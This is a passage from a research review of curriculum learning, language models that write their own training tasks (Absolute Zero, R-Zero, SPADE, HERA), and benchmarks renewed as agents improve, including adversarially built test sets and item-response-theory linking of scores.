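The simple correction works less well when the student needs practice with a rare condition. In a second task, a car drives on tracks with invisible ice. Only about 6% of sections are icy on average, so sampling ice at its true frequency gives the student little experience of it. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, lets the teacher choose icy tracks but corrects what the student learns from them.

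At each step, SAMPLR copies the car's physical state into a second simulator. It uses the true frequencies of ice and the drive so far to work out how much ice to expect, then redraws the ice accordingly. The student chooses an action from what it sees on the real track, but learns from that action's result in the second simulator. Under the experiment's assumptions about ice, the expected share is (1 + k)/(16 + n) if k of the first n sections were icy. If 5 of the first 20 were icy, the expected share is 6/36, or about 17%, even if the teacher chose a track that is half ice.

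The researchers tested the agents on copies of Formula 1 tracks, where a higher score means faster and more complete laps:

| Ice on the test tracks | Random tracks | Level replay | Replay with true ice frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of sections | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

Both corrections work under normal conditions, but SAMPLR performs better on heavy ice. Ordinary level replay was worst in every row because it had shown the student *less* ice than random selection did. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happened because estimated regret grows with the size of the rewards, which are higher on dry tracks. SAMPLR requires knowing the true frequencies, so it would be hard to apply where nobody knows how common a hidden condition is. It also requires being able to reset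 the simulator to any state.

### What the regret estimates track

The ice result suggests that estimated regret can differ considerably from true regret. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns 0. A student that always solves a maze has no regret there, but if it predicts a reward of only 0.4, maximum Monte Carlo gives the maze a score of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. On a solvable maze that the student has never solved, the true regret is 1, but if the student correctly predicts 0, the estimate is 0 − 0 = 0.

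*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the two estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, spread evenly across student success rates from 0% to 100%. It compared each estimate with learnability, p × (1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. Learnability is 0.25 for a level solved half the time, 0.09 for one solved 90% of the time, and zero for one always or never solved.

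Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability, but was so noisy that it often ranked solved levels as highly as useful ones. The levels that each method stored give a clearer picture of the consequences:

| Method and score | Average success rate on stored levels | Average learnability |
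|---|---|---|
| Level replay, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Selection by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

Methods designed to find weaknesses spent much of their time on levels the student had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that errors in the student's reward predictions cause this, since rewards are hard to predict when the student sees only part of its surroundings.

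Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, has the student attempt thousands of random levels at regular intervals and keeps those with the highest learnability for training. In the worst-case tests described below, this simple method beat random levels and level replay in single-robot navigation and two grid-world tasks, and beat ACCEL wherever ACCEL applied. It also did better in navigation with several robots. The extra attempts add little time only when the simulator is fast, and the formula requires a clear distinction between success and failure.

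Choosing levels by regret worked well when the researchers could calculate a close approximation of it. In single-robot navigation, they selected the solvable levels with the highest failure rate. This matched the performance of Sampling for Learnability, which supports their view that the problem lies in how regret is estimated rather than in regret itself. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same rule selected unsolvable ones and performed poorly.

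*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that even exact regret can stop being a useful guide. For example, if a level hides a prize of 100 behind one of two identical doors, no student can tell which door is right, so even the best strategy has an average regret of 50. If the student's regret on every maze level is 40 or less, the teacher keeps choosing the door level and the student never improves at mazes. The paper proposes a refined objective that lets learning continue on the other levels.

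### Testing the worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues also changed how they tested students. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels and had each student attempt every level ten times. They then picked the levels on which that student did worst, for example the bottom 1%, and averaged its success over new attempts at those levels.

The new attempts are needed because the student does badly on some levels only by chance. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives an example in which the student's true success rate is 50% on every level and it makes four attempts at each. By chance, it will fail all four on about 6% of levels and succeed just once on another 25%. Its success rate on the worst quarter of levels will appear to be 19%, but new attempts on those same levels would succeed about 50% of the time.

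In the standard maze task, most methods did about equally well on the hand-made test mazes. Rutherford and colleagues found that selection by learnability was significantly more robust on the worst random mazes, a difference that did not show up on the hand-made ones.

### Newer estimates and an easy start

Researchers have since tried to improve the regret estimates or do without them. *TRACED* (2025) proposes a new approximation of regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, introduce another, along with a teacher that gets more frequent feedback on the levels it generates. They report that the combination consistently beats existing methods, especially in larger environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead uses learnability, citing Rutherford and colleagues'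 findings.

In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs of each combination. The methods included two simple controls that choose terrain at random but make some or all of it easier. Another method, a curriculum common in robotics, makes a piece of terrain harder when at least half the robots on it succeed, and easier when they don't get far enough.

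The table gives success rates for two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour. The random terrain is at a quarter of full difficulty, and the held-out terrain consists of structured obstacles such as stairs and trenches.

| Method | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty range | 35% | 30% | 21% | 22% |
| Random, easy only | 62% | 39% | 60% | 28% |
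| Robotics curriculum | 62% | 46% | 60% | 43% |
| PAIRED | 29% | 37% | 23% | 27% |
| Level replay | 46% | 38% | 34% | 37% |
| Replay by learnability | 45% | 41% | 31% | 45% |
| ACCEL | 54% | 45% | 55% | 38% |

On random terrain, making the training easy worked at least as well as ACCEL for these two robots, partly because the test terrain was fairly easy. But training on the full range was never among the best methods, even on the full-difficulty terrain it trained on. A robot that keeps falling over may learn little from hard terrain.

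Easy training was much less successful on the held-out terrain, where adapting the levels to the student had a clearer benefit. On three of the five robots, the best method on random terrain was not the best on held-out terrain. No method was among the best in every test, and on a fourth robot, Spot, all 14 methods scored within four points of one another on random terrain. These results are for a fixed amount of training, and Go1 and Barkour were still improving when it ended. The benchmark uses learnability to score levels for replay, so it does not directly test Rutherford and colleagues' full method.

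### What a small hand-made set can show

A hand-made test set is useful because the teacher can't influence it, every method faces the same levels, and it can include structures that random generation would almost never produce, such as a labyrinth. A student that solves a labyrinth after training only on scattered blocks has learned something that carries over to at least one very different level. Repeated failure on a solvable level is even clearer evidence, because it reveals a definite weakness.

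Success on a few levels is much weaker evidence of robustness. Suppose a student reliably fails 10% of all levels. The probability that eight levels drawn at random include none of these is 0.9^8, or 43%. Even a perfect result on eight random levels would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 31% of levels. This calculation doesn't apply to hand-made levels, because nobody drew them at random from the levels the agent will face. More attempts on the same eight mazes measure performance on those mazes more precisely, but provide no information about other mazes.

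A large random sample gives a better estimate of how often the student fails, and the worst-case test measures how badly it does on its weakest levels. But both depend on the generator, which may rarely produce stairs or labyrinths, so researchers need structured tests as well. A sample can also miss rare failures that a targeted search would find, such as those attackers found in KataGo. Researchers could test for these by freezing the finished student and training a new teacher to find solvable levels that the student fails. The largest regret found would be a lower bound on the student's maximum regret.

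## Language-model agents that write their own training tasks

Methods such as ACCEL choose settings within a simulator, and the simulator determines whether the agent succeeded. A language model can instead write new tasks in words or code. This allows a much wider range of tasks, but each task needs a source for its correct answer. In self-generated training, a proposer writes the tasks and a solver attempts them. Both usually start as copies of the same language model, or are one model with two sets of instructions.

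### Answers from running code

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles, and all the tasks concern short Python programs. A task has three parts: a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Each round goes as follows:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different program and input. For program-writing tasks, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs.
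2. Python runs the program. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the answer key.
3. The solver attempts the task, and Python checks the result. If the solver had to write a program, Python tests it on examples the solver hasn't seen.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model, making well-rewarded solutions and well-rewarded proposals more likely.

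The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is correct. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, estimated from several attempts, or zero if the attempts all succeed or all fail. The first run began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

### Answers by majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) trains two copies of a model, one to write mathematics questions and one to solve them, keeping each fixed while the other learns. Running code can't settle questions written in ordinary language, so the method treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

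The solver answers each proposed question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Before the penalty, a question with five matching answers earns 1, one with seven earns 0.6, and one with ten earns 0. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those with three to seven matching answers. The solver trains on these and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the label, even if the label is wrong.

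### Why the success rate stays near one half

Suppose a solver has ability a, a question has difficulty d, and success depends only on the difference between them:

success rate = g(a − d)

where g is an increasing function and g(0) = 1/2. R-Zero's reward peaks at a success rate of 1/2, so the proposer does best by choosing d = a. If training raises the solver's ability by Δ, its success rate on the old questions rises to g(Δ). But the proposer's best choice is now d = a + Δ, and on the new questions the solver's success rate is

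g((a + Δ) − (a + Δ)) = g(0) = 1/2

On the Elo scale, for example, a gain of 100 points would raise the solver's score on the old questions from 50% to 64%, and the new questions would bring it back to 50%. Because Δ cancels out, the solver would also score 50% on the new questions if it had gained 1,000 points or none.

A real proposer will not hit the target exactly, but every question that passes the filter has between 30% and 70% matching answers, so the average stays in that range however good the solver is. The average can rise while the solver trains on a fixed batch, then fall when the next batch arrives.

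Absolute Zero's reward favours harder tasks. With n attempts at a task whose true success rate is p, the proposer's expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

The second term removes the reward when every attempt fails. With ten attempts, the expected reward is highest at a success rate of about 23%. A proposer that always reached this target would keep the solver's success rate near 23%, so the rate would again not measure progress.

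### Gains on outside tests

Evidence of progress therefore has to come from questions that the proposer did not write. Zhao and colleagues tested their models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
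| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter coder model averaged 50.4 overall, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems, but the two models started from different versions of Qwen. When both methods started from the same Llama model, training on human-selected problems gave the larger gain, 4.5 points against 3.2.

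Some of the mathematical ability was probably already easy to obtain. Absolute Zero raised the plain 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score from 27.5 to 38.4, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version already scored 37.0.

R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 42.6 to 49.1 on seven mathematics benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also trained a solver on questions from an untrained proposer. After one round, this solver scored 44.4, compared with 48.1 for the full method. An 8-billion-parameter model started at 49.2 and reached 51.9 with the untrained proposer and 53.4 with the full method, so most of its first-round gain did not depend on training the proposer.

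### Further rounds and worse labels

R-Zero's benefit came mostly from the first round. Huang and colleagues used Google's Gemini to check how many of the majority-vote labels were correct:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion model, mathematics score | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| 4-billion model, correct labels | – | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
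| 0.6-billion model, mathematics score | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 0.6-billion model, correct labels | – | 70.6% | 53.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |

An earlier check, with GPT-4o as the judge, found a smaller drop over three rounds, from 79% to 63%. The figures depend on the judge and the sample, but in both checks the labels got worse as the questions got harder.

The larger model kept improving for longer, although its labels were about as inaccurate as the smaller model's. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels can't fully explain the decline. They suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases, but they did not isolate this effect. An operator needs outside tests to decide when to stop training. The final result should come from a different set of tests, because the operator used the first set to choose the round.

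Huang and colleagues also ran a cross-time test. They took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the truth:

| Questions from | Original model | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Round 2 | 52.5% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| Round 3 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% |

The solver's score on questions from its own round fell from 59.0% to 51.5% and then 50.5%, but the third solver did best on all three sets of questions. The first solver's scores fell from 59% to 47% across the sets, so the questions did get harder for it. The third solver beat the first by only 0.5 to 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error for 200 questions. Most of the measurable progress again came from the first round.

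### Tool use and whole environments

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to agents that call software tools. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call. Simple checks confirm that the tool is on the list, that the call includes every required value, and that those values appear in the request. The proposer's reward is highest across a range of success rates around one half, so small sampling errors don't lower the reward for a good task.

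Across several tool-use benchmarks, the trained agent achieved a relative improvement of 92.5% over its starting model and also beat agents trained on human-supervised data in the same setting. Its score nearly doubled, which is easier when the starting score is low. Acikgoz and colleagues report that the improvement was not sustained with a fixed proposer and that the two roles needed separate models. They say that a related system, Dr. Zero, applies self-play without outside data to question answering with a search tool.

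In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes whole environments as Python programs, and a hint for each. The solver tries the environment with and without the hint, and the proposer's reward is the difference in score. If the solver succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, the difference is 50 percentage points. The hint thus replaces PAIRED's second agent in estimating regret, and impossible environments again give the proposer no reward.

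The estimate can still be high for environments that teach nothing useful, such as one where the agent must guess an arbitrary password that the hint reveals, so outside tests are needed here too. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the strongest fixed-environment method on eight held-out benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. Liu and colleagues also found that the full system beat versions that did not adapt or that lacked some of its components.

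### HERA: changing the harness and the tasks in turn

The systems above retrain the language model, but *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps it fixed and changes the harness. The aim is for agents to recognise impossible tasks and stop, without giving up on tasks they could complete.

Every task has a feasible and an infeasible version with identical instructions. In one example, a team plans outdoor work in Los Angeles and must postpone it if the temperature reaches 95°F, the chance of rain exceeds 40% or winds may exceed 20 mph. In the feasible version, the forecast is 93°F with no chance of rain and light wind, so the agent should tell the team to go ahead. In the infeasible version, the chance of rain is missing and no other tool provides it, so the agent should report what it found and decline to make the decision.

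Paired success requires the right behaviour on both versions. An agent that always abstained would score 100% on abstention but 0% on paired success.

The procedure starts with 20 pairs and runs for six rounds. In each round, the agent attempts all the current pairs and a language model diagnoses its failures. Other models use the diagnosis to design five new pairs that target the same weaknesses. The whole batch joins the pool only if the current harness fails to abstain on at least two of its five infeasible tasks. The pool grows to 50 pairs by the end.

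Next, a coding agent rewrites the harness four times, each time using the previous version's failures on the enlarged pool. It may change the prompts, memory, internal tools and control logic, but not the environments or the scoring. Luo and colleagues compare the four versions with the current harness on 15 fixed validation pairs. A new version can replace the current one only if neither abstention nor paired success falls and at least one rises. Since the agent attempts each validation task once, a single lucky result can decide whether the harness is replaced. Unlike the guarantees of Cai and colleagues, the rule does not allow for sampling error.

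The final test uses 60 other pairs, which play no part in writing tasks or choosing harnesses. Luo and colleagues compared HERA with simpler methods, all running on the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The last two columns give results on HERA's own training pool:

| Method | Abstention, held-out | Feasible tasks completed, held-out | Paired success, held-out | Paired success, first 20 pairs | Paired success, all 50 pairs |
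|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% | – | – |
| Original harness told to abstain when necessary | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% | – | – |
| Harness changes, tasks fixed | 76.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% | 75% | 46% |
| Harness changes, untargeted tasks added | 80.0% | 75.0% | 65.0% | 75% | 58% |
| Harness changes, tasks target the original harness's failures | 78.3% | 75.0% | 73.3% | 85% | 68% |
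| HERA | 83.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 85% | 78% |

With HERA's harness, the agent abstained correctly on 50 of the 60 infeasible tasks, up from 37 with the original, and completed more of the feasible ones. The extra instruction made the agent abstain more often but lowered its success on feasible tasks, which is why both measures matter.

HERA's final harness succeeded on 17 of the first 20 pairs (85%) and 22 of the 30 added later, for a total of 39 of 50 (78%). Both percentages describe the same harness, so the difference does not show a decline over time. The later pairs were harder for it, as expected of tasks written to expose weaknesses.

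Luo and colleagues tested successive harnesses on each batch of task pairs to track change over time. The last update raised both abstention and feasible-task completion on the newest batch from 60% to 80%, which is one more success on each measure, since a batch has five pairs. Performance on the feasible versions of earlier tasks stayed roughly stable.

The evidence for updating the tasks after every round is much weaker than the evidence for changing the harness. On the full training pool, HERA beat a simpler method, which used only the original harness's failures, by 10 points in paired success. But HERA had an advantage on this pool because it had trained on all of it. On the held-out pairs, the simpler method succeeded on 44 pairs and HERA on 42, a difference of 3.3 points, while HERA correctly abstained on three more infeasible tasks. Differences this small could be due to chance.

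### Tasks that the checker can't handle

A proposer can write only tasks that its checker will accept. Absolute Zero excludes programs whose output depends on chance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero suits only subjects with objectively correct answers, which leaves out creative writing and most conversation. A solver could get much better at the permitted tasks without improving at anything else.

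Tests in other subjects help to detect narrowing. Absolute Zero trained only on code, but its two main 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics. Comparable models trained on human-selected coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points. R-Zero also worked about as well when Huang and colleagues removed the instruction to write mathematics questions. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 35.0 on three general reasoning benchmarks without the instruction and 34.5 with it. These results are evidence against extreme narrowing, though all the tests have answers that are easy to mark.

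The tasks can also narrow within a subject. In a student project at Stanford, *CS224R Final Report*, the proposer settled on a single, high level of difficulty. The solver's average accuracy fell during training to 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for the project's earlier baseline. A stronger reward for variety raised accuracy to about 51%. R-Zero penalizes similar questions for the same reason. Without the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 in mathematics after one round instead of 48.1.

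### Errors that proposer and solver share

Majority voting fails when the solver gives the same wrong answer more often than the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the solver answers 12 four times and 15 six times. The vote makes 15 the label, and the question passes R-Zero's filter. Training then rewards the wrong answer. Agreement with the label could rise from 60% to 100% while true accuracy falls from 40% to zero.

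The filter only partly protects against unreliable labels. It removes questions with very scattered answers, which may be ambiguous, but also those with the strongest agreement, whose labels are probably the most reliable. Still, removing the filter lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning tests from 30.4 to 24.3. This comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from better labels and how much from more suitable difficulty.

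Using separate models for the two roles also helped R-Zero. When one model did both, 63.4% of the first-round labels were correct, compared with 71.0% for separate models. By the third round, the figures had fallen to 32.6% and 48.8%. The single model's mathematics score peaked after the first round and then declined. Absolute Zero can use one model for both roles, probably because Python supplies the answers.

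Other methods use several versions of the solver or add outside material. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer for questions on which the versions disagree. This could expose a mistake made by one version, but not one made by all of them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the proposer human-written examples and includes human questions in the training pool. SPADE's proposer works from documents, which Liu and colleagues found important to its success. They argue that a model without outside material can't set challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its own errors.

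HERA has a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solve each feasible task before accepting it. For the infeasible version, HERA must identify what makes the task impossible, look for other routes to a solution, and confirm that undoing the change makes the task solvable again; a failed attempt alone is not enough. These checks target specific kinds of faulty task, but Luo and colleagues did not measure how much each check contributes.

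### Held-out tasks from the same pipeline

The same pipeline produced HERA's training tasks and its 60 held-out pairs. Luo and colleagues used different subject areas for the two sets, then reviewed and revised the held-out pairs by hand. They caution that separating individual tasks does not guarantee that the underlying environments or sources are unrelated.

The two sets share a more basic limitation. Both versions of a pair use the same request, so the obstacle in an impossible task is always in the environment, such as a missing record or permission, rather than in the request. A harness could learn to check for such obstacles and still fail to notice when a user asks for two incompatible things. Adding more of these pairs to the held-out set would not reveal this weakness.

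Luo and colleagues also tried the final harness on 19 other language models without adjusting it. Abstention improved for all of them, by 15.3 points on average, and paired success rose by 12.5 points. Completion of feasible tasks fell for six of the 19, in the worst case from 83.3% to 78.3%. The harness therefore isn't tailored to one model, but it may still be tailored to the pipeline's style of task, because every model faced the same 60 pairs. Running it on abstention tasks built by another team, such as the AgentAbstain collection that Luo and colleagues cite, could test this.

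## Test suites that are renewed as agents improve

Outside tests are the usual check on systems that write their own tasks, but they become less useful as agents improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish better agents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

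Answers can also leak into training data. OpenAI's model might have been trained on older vulnerabilities, so the company built another version of ExploitBench using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

A new version restores the room for improvement but breaks the comparison with old scores.

### Versions produced by controlled edits

One approach is to record exactly what changes between versions. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProEvolve, which tests agents that use software tools to serve a simulated customer. It represents each environment as a graph. The nodes are pieces of information, such as a user's ID or the items in an order, and the edges are relations or tools that lead from one piece to another. A language model proposes an edit to the graph, and the system rewrites the tools, data formats and software tests to match.

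ProEvolve makes the same three edits in every sequence of versions. It first adds a capability, such as buy-now-pay-later, then adds shortcuts, such as a tool that fetches past purchases in one step instead of several, and finally removes some tools or data.

ProEvolve started from one online shop with 51 tools and generated 50 sequences containing 150 new versions in total. The published total of 200 versions also counts the original shop once per sequence. The shop versions come with 3,000 tasks, and a smaller pilot for airline bookings has five sequences and 300 tasks. In 96% of the new shop versions, no software test failure indicated a broken tool.

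An agent's score is the share of steps in a task at which it obtains the facts the customer needs, by whatever route:

| Model | Original shop | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

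Qwen3 was the best model in the original shop and the worst in the final version. Li and colleagues measure robustness to removed tools by comparing these two versions, which makes Qwen3 the least robust, with a loss of 22 points. But that comparison also includes the effects of two other edits. GPT-5 lost the most relative to the version just before the removal, at 32 points, while Qwen3 lost 10 and DeepSeek 3.

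Even this comparison mixes the effect of an edit with the effect of new tasks, because ProEvolve draws new tasks from each version's graph. Repeating the tasks that are possible both before and after an edit would isolate the edit's effect.

Experience with old versions helped little. When agents received full records of earlier interactions, four of the five models made fewer tool calls on average, but only DeepSeek's success rate rose by more than a point, and Gemini's fell by 7 points. Records of tools that have since changed or disappeared can mislead an agent.

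### Tasks and checkers that follow the agents

ProEvolve's edits don't depend on how well any agent performs. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, which uses agents' runs to decide what to test next. In its tasks, agents operate desktop programs, such as a spreadsheet or an image editor.

The main experiment started with 100 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and developed each one over four rounds. Five agents attempted every version, for 2,500 runs in total. After each round, the system used the runs of only three agents to work out which tasks they had mastered, which only some could solve, and which none could. It then wrote a successor to each task that was harder, used more software features, or both, while keeping the original's central requirement.

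Each new task also needs a new checker, which inspects the state of the program and gives partial credit for each requirement met. The system keeps, changes, removes or adds individual checks. One AI agent writes the checker while another, which can't see the checker, produces a correctly finished state. Each then reviews the other's work. Human judges agreed with the checkers on 84% of 400 runs by the agent Kimi.

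| Agent | Steered the tasks? | Original tasks | Round 1 | Round 4 | Fully solved in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | Yes | 89.0 | 64.8 | 53.6 | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Yes | 80.0 | 61.2 | 49.3 | 16% |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | Yes | 78.0 | 61.7 | 44.6 | 13% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | No | 73.0 | 59.5 | 46.1 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 68.0 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 18% |

The renewed tasks were harder and covered 464 distinct software operations, up from 127. But part of the fall in scores may come from the limit of 50 steps per run. Qwen averaged 47.1 steps in round 4, so many of its runs must have ended at or near the limit.

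Harder tasks did not separate the agents better overall. The gap between the best and worst agent shrank from 21 points to less than 10. Wang and colleagues instead cite a measure of informativeness, 4p(1 − p), where p is the agents' average score on a task. The average of this measure rose by 20.8 points to 69.7 out of 100. But a task on which every agent earns exactly half the credit gets the maximum value, even though it does not distinguish between them.

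From the original tasks to round 4, the three steering agents lost 31 to 35 points and the other two lost 24 to 27. Almost all of this difference arose in round 1. Between rounds 1 and 4, the steering agents lost 13.4 points on average and the others lost 12.7. The difference could mean that the tasks had become tailored to the steering agents' weaknesses, but the checkers also changed in round 1, and the steering agents had started with higher scores. GPT-5.5 was not a fully independent control, because it also wrote the new tasks and checkers.

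CUA-SEE can also build a separate series of tasks for each agent, moving to harder tasks after a success and easier ones after a failure. This helps locate an agent's limits, but the agents' raw scores are not comparable because each agent faces different tasks.

### Choosing questions that a model fails

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, including 45 that both get right. A test-maker who wants a harder test keeps only the 40 questions that A got wrong. A's recorded score on these is zero, while B gets 15 of them right and scores 37.5%. A weaker model that answered only 45 of the original questions correctly, including 10 of these 40, would score 25% and also rank above A. If the test-maker had instead kept the questions that B got wrong, B would rank last.

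If the models' answers vary between attempts, A will do somewhat better on a second try, because some of its failures were bad luck. The questions it reliably gets wrong would still lower its score.

For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Yixin Nie and colleagues had people write reasoning questions until a model got one wrong, and had other people check the answers. BERT, the model used in the first round, scored zero on that round's test questions because the test included only questions it had got wrong. In 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues presented Dynabench, a public platform that applied the method to several language tasks and replaced models with stronger ones once people had learned to fool them.

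Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that adversarially constructed tests guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities that researchers want to measure. Jason Phang and colleagues investigated the problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) by using 18 models to filter easy questions out of existing tests. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models depended heavily on which model did the filtering. Filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the added difficulty may have come from doubtful answers. In smaller experiments on questions that people had written to fool a particular model, including those in *Adversarial NLI*, that model scored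 disproportionately badly.

Questions written to fool a model may still be useful for training, although the evidence is mixed. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied set of other tests. Eric Wallace and colleagues (2022) collected adversarial questions over 20 rounds. On a test written by experts, models trained on these questions made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary ones, perhaps because many rounds cover more kinds of mistake.

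### Linking one version to the next

Anchor tasks, which stay the same across versions, make it possible to put scores from different versions on one scale. The usual method is item response theory, which estimates agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties together. A common form is

chance of success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the task separates weaker agents from stronger ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a is 1 and c is 0, so an agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If the model is correct, the difference in ability between two agents doesn't depend on which tasks they attempt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* calls this test-free measurement.

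Suppose an old agent takes version 1 of a test and a new agent takes version 2, and both versions include the same anchor tasks. We can set the anchors' difficulty to 0. The old agent solves 50% of them, so its ability is 0, while the new agent solves 73%, so its ability is 1. Their success rates on the other tasks then determine how difficult those tasks are:

| | Version 1's other tasks | Anchor tasks | Version 2's other tasks |
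|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated difficulty | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Old agent, ability 0 | 73% | 50% | 12% (predicted) |
| New agent, ability 1 | 88% (predicted) | 73% | 27% |

On the other tasks alone, success fell from 73% to 27%. The anchors show that the new agent is better and that version 2 is much harder.

Agents that take both versions can also link them. Without shared tasks or agents, the versions cannot be linked, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty in one version would leave all its predicted scores unchanged.

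### Epoch AI's combined scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty, and α how steeply scores rise with capability. The links come from models that have taken several benchmarks. The original analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI requires at least four scores per model.

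The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then refits its statistical model as results arrive, so earlier scores can change. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's later table gives 162.5 and 161.7. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the order of the two models is uncertain. On the same page, Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

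*Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to its own separate collection of agent results and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's index across 74 models. This supports the broad order of the models, but a rank correlation can't show whether ten points represent the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

Saturation makes such estimates less precise, since the curve is only about a fifth as steep at a score of 95% as at 50%. In a toy model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, one score gives an estimate of 161.6 on Epoch's scale with an uncertainty of 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 with an uncertainty of 4.

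### What linking assumes

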